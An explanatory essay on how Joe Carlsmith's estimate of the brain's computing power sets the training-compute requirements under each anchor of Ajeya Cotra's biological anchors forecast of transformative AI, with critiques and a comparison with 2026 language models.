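# How Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power enters Cotra's biological anchors forecast

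## What did Carlsmith estimate, and what was Cotra trying to forecast?

The biological anchors method is a way to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) by using facts about brains, genomes and evolution to guess how much computation a very capable AI system would need. Ajeya Cotra set it out in a long draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020; TAI means transformative AI). Its main biological input came from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), in which her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. How it should spend that money depends partly on how soon such AI might arrive.

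Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already tried to forecast AI by asking when a computer as powerful as the brain would become available. The standard objection is that a powerful computer is useless without the right software. In modern machine learning, developers get most of that software by training a neural network. They run the network on a vast number of examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. This takes far more computation than using the finished network. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec and Kurzweil had dealt with software by separate arguments, whereas Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to produce the software by training.

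Carlsmith and Cotra both measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. FLOP/s measures how fast a brain or chip computes, and FLOP measures the total computation used in a training run. The uncertainties are so large that they mostly work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000.

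### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, and to perform it as well. "Brain FLOP/s" is a convenient name for this quantity. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, so the computer doesn't have to be conscious or work like a brain. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it.

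Carlsmith was trained in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists, with some physicists and computer scientists. They disagreed, and he concedes that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He used four methods to estimate the brain's computing power, and gave by far the most weight to the one he calls mechanistic.

In the mechanistic method, one asks how much computation it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Simulating every molecule would take an absurd amount. Carlsmith's shortcut is that whatever happens inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or summarise the rest. Neurons signal mainly by electrical spikes, which act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. The core of the estimate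 is one multiplication:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's synapse count comes from roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. His firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. He based it mostly on the brain's energy use. By one calculation he cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike corresponds to a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. The high figure of 100 covers a published model that needs at least 40, and leaves room for complications that are not yet well understood.

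The middle of this range, on a scale of powers of ten, is 10^15. Cotra explained the figure in much the same way in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that each synapse fires about once a second and does one to ten FLOP each time.

The range has to cover more than synapses. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each neuron between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing whether to fire. The top figure is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of a neuron's membrane. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his shorter summary, Carlsmith (2020) expects many computational neuroscientists to think that level of detail unnecessary. Learning is more uncertain, though various models of it also fit within the range. Carlsmith guesses that the brain's other signalling channels, such as diffusing chemicals and non-neuronal cells, add little to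 the total, because they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to tasks.

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a lot. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, before counting the FLOP in each. One deep-learning model of a single cortical neuron needs so much computation that scaling it up to the whole brain could give about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a system that used less computation might do the same work. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing. He also warned that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is required.

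The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already approximate, and scales up to the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina gives 10^12 to 10^20, depending on the model, which is too wide a range to constrain the estimate much. Comparing the visual cortex with image-recognition networks gives about 10^13 to 3×10^17, but this depends on two inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up". He takes the comparison as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

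The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with the same power could do at most about 7×10^21 standard FLOP/s. The FLOP/s needed to match the brain could in principle be higher, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs. But several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far below this limit, and Carlsmith partly defers to them.

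The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast the brain moves information around, using the relationship between the two in existing computers. The research group AI Impacts used this method to estimate between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s. A looser comparison with a single graphics chip, the V100, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports these estimates but did not check them.

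Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Together, these estimates allow for an almost 50% chance that the requirement is above 10^15 FLOP/s, with most of that probability between 10^15 and 10^21.

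The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a judgement about how much computing power would be enough, not a measurement of the brain. A machine might need less. Carlsmith compares the estimate to studying the only known bridge in order to build another out of bricks. The builder could work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not how few a more skilled builder could use. The figure also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which matter in real computers. Nor was it a prediction that brain-like AI was close. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, already ran at 4×10^17 FLOP/s. If the estimate is right, hardware fast enough to run such a system already existed, even though nobody had built the system itself.

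### Cotra's forecast

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train that missing system. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the interview with Filan, she specified that the economy would grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She couldn't estimate a training cost from that definition alone, so she narrowed it to a transformative model, a single trained model whose many copies would have that effect. She acknowledged that this was a stand-in, since a collection of narrower systems might have the same effect sooner, or a shortage of training data might cause delays even after the computation had become affordable.

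Cotra's forecast has two halves. She first estimates the training compute of a transformative model, meaning the total FLOP used to train it, assuming developers use 2020 methods. Her estimate is a probability distribution that, she told Filan, spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She then estimates the year in which a project could afford that much compute, given trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The probability for any given year is the chance that a project could buy enough compute to meet the requirement, as reduced by algorithmic progress.

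A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a language model, it is the time taken to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second. Cotra measures inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs, in FLOP per subjective second so that a model's speed doesn't affect the comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in a 2022 guide to her draft that a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times faster than a person uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as the person does.

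The effective horizon length is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft may have to run until the game ends to get any. Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty about models of roughly brain size.

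An anchor, in her vocabulary, is a hypothesis that ties the training compute of a transformative model to a biological quantity. There are six:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that one human brain performs between birth and about age 32.
- The short-horizon neural network anchor assumes a model scaled to brain FLOP/s, with an effective horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes of subjective time.
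- The medium-horizon neural network anchor assumes the same model with a horizon of 17 minutes to about 12 days.
- The long-horizon neural network anchor assumes the same model again, with a horizon of about 12 days to 32 years.
- The genome anchor keeps the model's inference compute but allows it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.
- The evolution anchor starts from the computation performed in all animal brains since the first neurons.

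Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that a transformative model needs more computation than even the highest anchor implies. According to Epoch AI, combining these weights with her projections of how much computation projects could afford gives a 10% chance that enough for a transformative model is affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052, and about a 78% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure is well below 100% partly because she assumed no transformative AI this century in the 10% of cases where every anchor is too low.

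Cotra rounded her median to 2050, and *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, gives the forecast as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The year 2036 comes from Karnofsky's guess in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that one of her aims had loosely been to check whether there was a good case for this guess. She also thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for the near future, when unforeseen obstacles would matter most, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

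### How the two reports are linked

Carlsmith writes that Cotra's investigation "draws on my analysis", but he also chose FLOP/s as his measure mainly because her framework needed it. Her draft is dated July 2020 and his full report came out on 11 September, but she had access to his research before he published it, and her draft cites "Joe's report" for the number of synapses and how often they fire. She gives the rate as 0.1 to 2 times a second, while his published report gives 0.1 to 1, a difference too small to matter when everything else is uncertain by factors of ten. Cotra released her draft a week after his report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a warning that its numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

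Cotra took the brain figure from Carlsmith, so her use of it doesn't independently support it. She told Filan that brain FLOP/s was the most important parameter in the model, important enough to have a second person investigate just that, and that she was generally happy to go with what Carlsmith found.

Cotra needed a central estimate with uncertainty on both sides. Carlsmith's headline claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough implies only that the median requirement is 10^15 or less, and it could be a good deal less. A less prominent figure of his is closer to what she needed. For one specific type of brain model, his best-guess median is also around 10^15. Cotra centres her own distribution for the brain there, then multiplies by ten to get from a brain to an AI model.

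## Why does the model assume an AI needs ten times the brain's computation?

Carlsmith pointed out that a machine might match the brain with less than 10^15 FLOP/s. But a neural network designed in 2020 might need more, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to produce tricks that engineers haven't found. Cotra leaned towards the second possibility and centred her estimate of a transformative model's inference compute on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain.

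Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side, for a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^19. The factor of ten is small compared with that range, but it shifts the whole distribution and affects the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, which together carry 75% of the weight by Epoch AI's figures.

Cotra describes the factor of ten as a modest adjustment for how sophisticated neural network architectures seemed in 2020. Her estimates of training computation assume 2020 methods, so the factor applies to machine learning as it stood that year.

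### Human engineering compared with nature

Part of the case for the adjustment comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on her draft. He collected problems that both people and evolution have solved, and estimated how much less efficient the human solution is. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reproduces the results in *Biological Anchors*, his review of the debate over Cotra's draft.

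| Human artefact | Natural counterpart | Efficiency of the artefact in use |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machine locomotion | Animal locomotion | About 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Slightly better |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | 10 to 100 times worse |

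The figures are rough. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average, and Christiano guessed that the kidneys need about half a watt. Overall, he judged that human artefacts are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient to run than their natural counterparts, and worse by a further factor of 100 to 10,000 in the cost of making them. He estimated that the fastest-growing water plants take about half a day to recover the energy used to make them, while a solar panel takes about 4,000 days.

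If AI systems follow the same pattern, they will need more computation than a brain to do the same work. A factor of ten is at the low end of what the pattern suggests.

The comparison between a chip and the brain is a poor guide to this factor, although it looks like the most relevant one. Christiano assumed that a V100 chip does 5×10^13 FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain does 10^15 on 20 watts, which makes the brain about 300 times more efficient. He then reduced the gap to between 10 and 100 times, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain-like system would need. The comparison measures energy per operation, but Cotra needed to know how many operations a machine must perform to do what a brain does, and a chip that wastes energy doesn't need more operations. The calculation also assumes that the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the figure it is supposed to help adjust.

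David Schneider-Joseph made a broader objection in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He pointed out that dialysis machines and solar panels had little to do with how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020. The same comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a serious problem for an estimate meant for 2020, because Cotra's model then subtracts the algorithmic progress made after that year. Someone using the same artefacts in 2000 would have started from about the same number, but with 20 more years of progress to subtract.

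He overstates this slightly. Christiano thought that the energy efficiency of chips had improved about tenfold every five years since 2000, so the chip would have compared far worse with the brain back then. But Cotra's model counts hardware progress separately, so this improvement doesn't fix the argument.

Schneider-Joseph reports that Cotra estimated AI to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one, but Part 3 of Cotra's draft gives a single order of magnitude. The larger number is in the middle of Christiano's range for artefacts. According to Alexander, Cotra combined the artefacts with a comparison between AI systems and animals, which may be why she chose a smaller adjustment.

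### AI systems compared with animals

Some AI systems of 2020 used about as much computation as an insect's brain. If they were also about as capable as insects, then AI needed roughly as much computation as a brain to match its abilities, and the same might hold at human scale. In Alexander's account, Cotra's example was AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft. It used about as much inference compute as a honeybee and struck her as about equally impressive. Alexander asks which ability she was judging them on.

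Comparing AI systems with animals can reveal very large errors in the estimate. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model needed ten orders of magnitude more computation than she had estimated, the AI systems of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, the same systems should have rivalled primates or large birds. Neither seemed true to her. But this argument relies on her assumptions about how training computation grows with model size, and it doesn't rule out an error of a factor of ten, or even 1,000, because there is no common scale for comparing a bee's abilities with those of an AI that plays StarCraft.

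Comparing AlphaStar with a bee may also make AI look more efficient than it is. AlphaStar only plays StarCraft II, while a bee flies, navigates, forages and recognises flowers with about a million neurons. A system trained for a single task should need less computation than an animal that does many. If AlphaStar is only on a par with the bee, then a system with the bee's whole range of abilities would probably have needed more computation than the bee. That is a reason to adjust the estimate upward somewhat, though it doesn't show by how much.

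Cotra also used her view of nature's efficiency to argue against much smaller models. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), she calls it "quite unlikely" that a transformative model could run on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. That would require neural network architectures much more efficient than the ones natural selection produced, and she thought the evidence from other technologies was against this.

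### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

All of this assumes that the brain's computation is a sensible place to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected that assumption in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the essay's central comparison, which Alexander quotes, he argued that nobody would conclude from the brain's 20 watts that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Brains and chips use energy too differently for us to infer one's needs from the other's. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know less about how either uses it.

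If he is right, the factor of ten is as unfounded as the brain estimate it multiplies. Without a reason to expect brains and machines to be similarly efficient, the true factor could as easily be a thousandth as a thousand.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power that went into useful computing, if AI started showing insect-like abilities at around insect-like levels of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation has this kind of track record, so his case rests on observed patterns, including the loose comparison with insects.

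His main argument, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), is that the method puts a bound on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. If training an enormous neural network would work, however wastefully, then by the time someone can afford to do it, somebody has probably built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. This holds even if the first such system uses computation quite differently from a brain.

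Yudkowsky had anticipated this, and doubted that the wasteful route would work at all. He mostly expected a network designed like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if developers scaled it up to human size. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design had a good chance of working. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky's view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that AI had kept improving mostly predictably as computation grew, and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning.

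The bounding argument is a sound defence of the method, but it doesn't support 10^16 as a best guess, because an upper bound can be far too high and still be correct. Cotra wanted a best guess. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she accepts that the possibility of routes that need less computation should make her probabilities too low. She adds that other distortions have the opposite effect, and that she reads the result as "a rough central estimate".

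A bound may not need the factor of ten. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher who joined the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, considered what would happen if researchers always found the best algorithm soon after they got the hardware to run it. If the brain's algorithms are the best possible, AI would match the brain once it had the same computing power, and if they are worse, AI would get there sooner. Either way, the bound is the brain's own 10^15. Kosoy found part of the assumption suspicious, and Christiano's table gives a reason to doubt it, since engineers usually lag behind evolution, and the factor of ten is in effect a guess about the size of that lag.

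### Current models

Yudkowsky thought that the brain's software was less than 1% as efficient as it could be in theory, so an AI could in theory need far less computation than the brain. Karnofsky took him to expect AGI software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and said he himself wouldn't bet on that for AGI built in the coming decades.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it does about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, so the relevant number is the count of active parameters. Taking a subjective second as about four tokens gives:

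inference compute ≈ 2 FLOP × active parameters × 4 tokens per subjective second

Intern-S1-Pro, an open-weight model for scientific reasoning, has a trillion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them per token, according to *Links for 2026-02-06* (2026). At four tokens per subjective second, that comes to about 1.8×10^11 FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of Cotra's central figure of 10^16. A model with a trillion active parameters would use 8×10^12. To reach 10^16, a model would need more than 10^15 active parameters. These results would be only two and a half times higher at ten passes through the network per second, the fastest rate Cotra considered and fast enough to match a fighter pilot's reactions.

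Intern-S1-Pro therefore falls in the range that Cotra thought quite unlikely for a transformative model. It also uses less computation than a mouse's brain, which has about 70 million neurons and would perform about 7×10^11 FLOP/s at the same rate per neuron as Carlsmith's figure for the human brain. A mouse can do many things that a language model can't, but comparisons with animals no longer give much reason to think that AI needs extra computation.

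These results are too low for models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to produce a 100-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much computation for each word of the answer. Arguably, though, the hidden tokens are part of the model's subjective time, since people also think before they speak.

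Comparing the computation used for whole tasks avoids that dispute. At 10^16 FLOP/s, an hour of human work corresponds to 3.6×10^19 FLOP. A model with a trillion active parameters would have to process about 18 million tokens to use that much, and Intern-S1-Pro about 800 million. The first model would match the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s at 1.8 million tokens per hour of human work. An AI agent can process millions of tokens on a hard task, especially if it makes several attempts, so a large model may not use far less computation than the brain on such tasks.

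None of this counts directly against 10^16 yet, because the models aren't transformative in Cotra's sense. The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. A small model that falls short of her standard doesn't show that a small model could meet it, and the leading companies mostly don't publish the size of their best systems, which may be much larger. Still, Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, was moving through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a day. If models with a trillion active parameters or fewer go on to transform the economy without very long reasoning, Cotra's central figure will have been more than 1,000 times too high. The bottom half of her range already looks more plausible than the top half, where a transformative model would need more than 1,000 trillion active parameters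 or an enormous amount of reasoning.

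## How does the brain figure set the cost of training under each anchor?

Cotra's central figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is the computation needed to run a transformative model. Training one takes far more, and how much the brain figure affects that amount depends on the anchor. Training computation grows with almost the square of the brain figure under the three neural network anchors, grows in proportion to it under the lifetime and genome anchors, and hardly depends on it under the evolution anchor.

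### The neural network anchors

Cotra estimates training compute for all three neural network anchors with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's inference compute in FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that count as one data point, so F × H is the compute used to run the model through one data point. P is the number of parameters. Training takes K × P^α data points, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8.

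P also depends on F. A typical network in 2020 did between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which is the processing of one input. Cotra expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second to keep up with a person. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra leaned towards the lower counts because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters so that they needed less data. She settled on dividing F by about 30, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

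Dividing by 30 is a rough choice, but the result doesn't depend on it much. For a language model the ratio is about 8, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token and four tokens per subjective second. Dividing by 8 instead would give nearly four times as many parameters, and so nearly three times as much training data.

The short-horizon anchor has a median horizon of about 32 subjective seconds. Putting that into the formula gives:

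data points = 1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^14

training FLOP = 10^16 × 32 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^32

That is about two data points per parameter, and some 660 million years of subjective experience in all.

Cotra's median for this anchor is about 10^31, roughly 20 times lower than the calculation above. She gave each quantity a probability distribution and combined the distributions, whereas the calculation above multiplies central values. The median of the combined distribution needn't equal the product of the separate medians, especially when one uncertain number (α) is the exponent of another (P). Rohin Shah, who summarised her draft for the Alignment Newsletter, also found that a shortcut didn't reproduce her figures. He started from 10^13 data points and got H × 10^29 FLOP, while her distributions centred on about H × 10^30, and he suspected the same cause. Her medians for the medium and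 long horizons are about 3×10^34 and 10^38.

These discrepancies don't affect how training compute responds to the brain figure. Since P is F divided by a constant, the formula reduces to:

training FLOP ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

A model that uses ten times as much computation to run therefore takes 10^1.8, or about 63, times as much to train. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. Her tenfold adjustment for the inefficiency of 2020 networks multiplies the training computation by about 63. Moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's main range to the top, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, multiplies the training computation by about 16 million.

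The exponent of 1.8 is only as reliable as α. Shah explains that many theoretical results imply α = 1, meaning that data needs grow in proportion to model size. The experimental evidence was mixed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* gave 1.39. Cotra put more weight on the first paper, which looked at how much data a model needs to reach a target accuracy, than on the second, which looked at how much data it takes to stop a model from memorising its examples. Across these values of α, a tenfold increase in F multiplies training compute by between 23 and 245.

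Later evidence favoured the theoretical value, α = 1. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best use of a training budget is to increase data in proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton applied this to Cotra's model in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2022 post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If a transformative model has to be 100,000 times larger than the models of the day, it will take ten times more computation to train than Cotra's exponent implies. With α = 1, training compute grows with the square of the brain figure, so a tenfold error in that figure becomes a hundredfold error in training compute.

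### The horizon length

The neural network anchors differ only in H. Cotra started from the long horizon, which she calls a "naive default". She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and standard training algorithms are far less efficient than that. Developers would probably have to use meta-learning, training the model to learn well. Animals presumably acquired the ability to learn well through natural selection, over generations lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might take a similar length of experience.

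But developers have ways to shorten the horizon. Human overseers can reward a model for actions whose benefits come much later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together into long plans. And the skills needed for tasks that last years may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, in which case most of the training examples can be short.

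Cotra's draft includes a simple model of how such a mixture might average out. Some fraction of the data trains the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what is left trains skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. If the fraction is 20%, the effective horizon is 4.4 years. If it is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and training takes about 150,000 times less computation. Nobody knew which fraction was more accurate, and Cotra found that people's differing intuitions about it explained much of their disagreement about timelines.

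Uncertainty about F matters just as much as uncertainty about horizon length. The three anchors together cover nine orders of magnitude of horizon length. Cotra's range for F, from 10^13 to 10^19, covers only six orders of magnitude, but the exponent of 1.8 turns these into nearly 11 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Cotra also tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^9 parameters. The formula gives about 2×10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (Her draft lists 10^11 parameters for this calculation, but her answer matches 3×10^9.) That price could easily explain why nobody had done it. This supports the formula only weakly, since any formula that gave a high enough cost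 would fit this fact too.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor skips model size and data altogether. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity, so the calculation is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, and it would have cost about $10 million in 2019. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child does, many companies could already have paid to train it.

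Cotra didn't expect that kind of efficiency, and put her median 1,000 times higher, at 10^27. Her main reason is that AI systems need much more experience than people do, and even systems that weren't close to transformative had used many human lifetimes of it. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI Five trained on the game Dota 2 for 200.

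She gives three other reasons. In the neural network anchors, her tenfold adjustment to F already raises training compute by almost two orders of magnitude, so a tenfold adjustment here would be too small. Training also seemed to her more like manufacturing an artefact than running one, and in Christiano's comparisons, human artefacts take about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Finally, evolution may give babies an intuitive grasp of things like faces or physics from birth, which an AI might have to learn. She calls the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and put a very wide distribution around it, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

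Byrnes objects that part of this adjustment counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted synapses and spikes into FLOP, the units of human-made computers. Byrnes uses electricity as an example. By his rough estimate, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying that by another 1,000 on the grounds that human artefacts are generally inefficient would make no sense, because the 200 kilowatts already reflects the computer's inefficiency.

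He goes further and argues that the right factor is well below one. A circuit of 30 neurons might only produce a regular wave, which a programmer could replace with one line of code that calculates a sine. An engineer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could run it directly, without simulating neurons.

Byrnes's objection to the comparison with manufacturing is convincing, but it doesn't address the evidence about data. Carlsmith's figure assumes that the computer has the right software, and AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes of practice suggest that engineers in 2020 didn't have it. Byrnes replies that a brain-like algorithm would learn from as little data as a brain does. But he assumes for the sake of argument that somebody discovers such an algorithm, whereas Cotra was estimating what training would cost with the methods of 2020.

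She also argued against the lifetime anchor on economic grounds. Even with the median at 10^27, the anchor implies a large probability that a company could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies had that much money and a strong incentive to spend it, yet none had produced such a model. The anchor also implies that the world economy could jump from about 3% growth to about 30% without passing through intermediate rates.

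To reflect this, she adjusted the distributions for all the anchors. She cut the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, to about zero. She did not discount requirements above 10^27 FLOP, and between the two thresholds the discount shrank as the requirement rose. She told Filan that if a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, she could hardly believe nobody had trained one, but if it cost $30 billion, she could infer nothing from the fact that nobody had. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% from each of the others.

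Byrnes answers that companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has invented, however little computing power it would need. His argument is a good reason not to rule out the lifetime anchor for later decades, but it doesn't support the anchor as an estimate for 2020. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5%.

The calculation multiplies by the brain figure once under this anchor, so a figure ten times higher means that training takes ten times as much computation. Lowering the figure has a weaker effect, because the range that Cotra discounts on economic grounds stays fixed. If the brain needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, the unadjusted median would fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP, in the middle of that range. The adjustment would then remove more of the distribution and push the median further back up.

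### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor uses the same formula as the neural network anchors, but fixes P at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. F then doesn't affect the amount of data, so the brain figure enters the calculation only once. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and the hope is that researchers could do something similar. Cutting the parameters from 3×10^14 to 7.5×10^8 reduces the data requirement about 30,000-fold. Cotra assumed a horizon of one to 32 years and got a median of about 3×10^33 FLOP.

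She doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. It would have to do millions of FLOP per parameter per second, far more than ordinary networks. If this were easy, researchers would already be doing it to save money on training. She preferred to read the anchor as a guess about how many long-horizon examples an ordinary network needs, but the video game problem counts against that reading too. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so with one hour-long example for each byte of the mouse genome, a model could have learned to pick up new games at a training cost of $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, without success. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

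For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all animal brains at once. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any moment:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The evolution anchor uses the human brain figure only as a comparison. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each add up to 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

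But the two figures assume much the same rate of computation per synapse. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s comes to a little over 1 FLOP/s for each. If synapses do more computation than Carlsmith thought, the nematode figure is probably too low as well, and the anchor rises by the same factor. An error in his count of human synapses would not change the anchor.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of this estimate. Several critics argue that Cotra left out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. One calculation puts this at around 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, too little to change the total, while a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the Earth would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also converted the solar energy that reaches the Earth into FLOP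 at the rate a human body does, and got an upper bound of 2×10^40, close to Cotra's number. Their conversion rate depends on the brain's FLOP/s, so the brain figure enters their calculation once.

Cotra thought training was unlikely to take more computation than evolution did. By her estimate, training AlphaStar used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons. She gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

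### Medians and weights

Cotra directly chose the weights of the four anchors that require the least compute, and they add up to 65%. She derived the other two from cumulative probabilities. She gave an 80% chance that the compute under the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor, which left weights of 15% and 10%. The medium horizon seemed most likely to her because methods for shortening horizons could plausibly reduce one of several months to hours or days. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and had drawn almost all of the criticism. Equal weights gave her a similar median date, but quite different probabilities for the next five to ten years.

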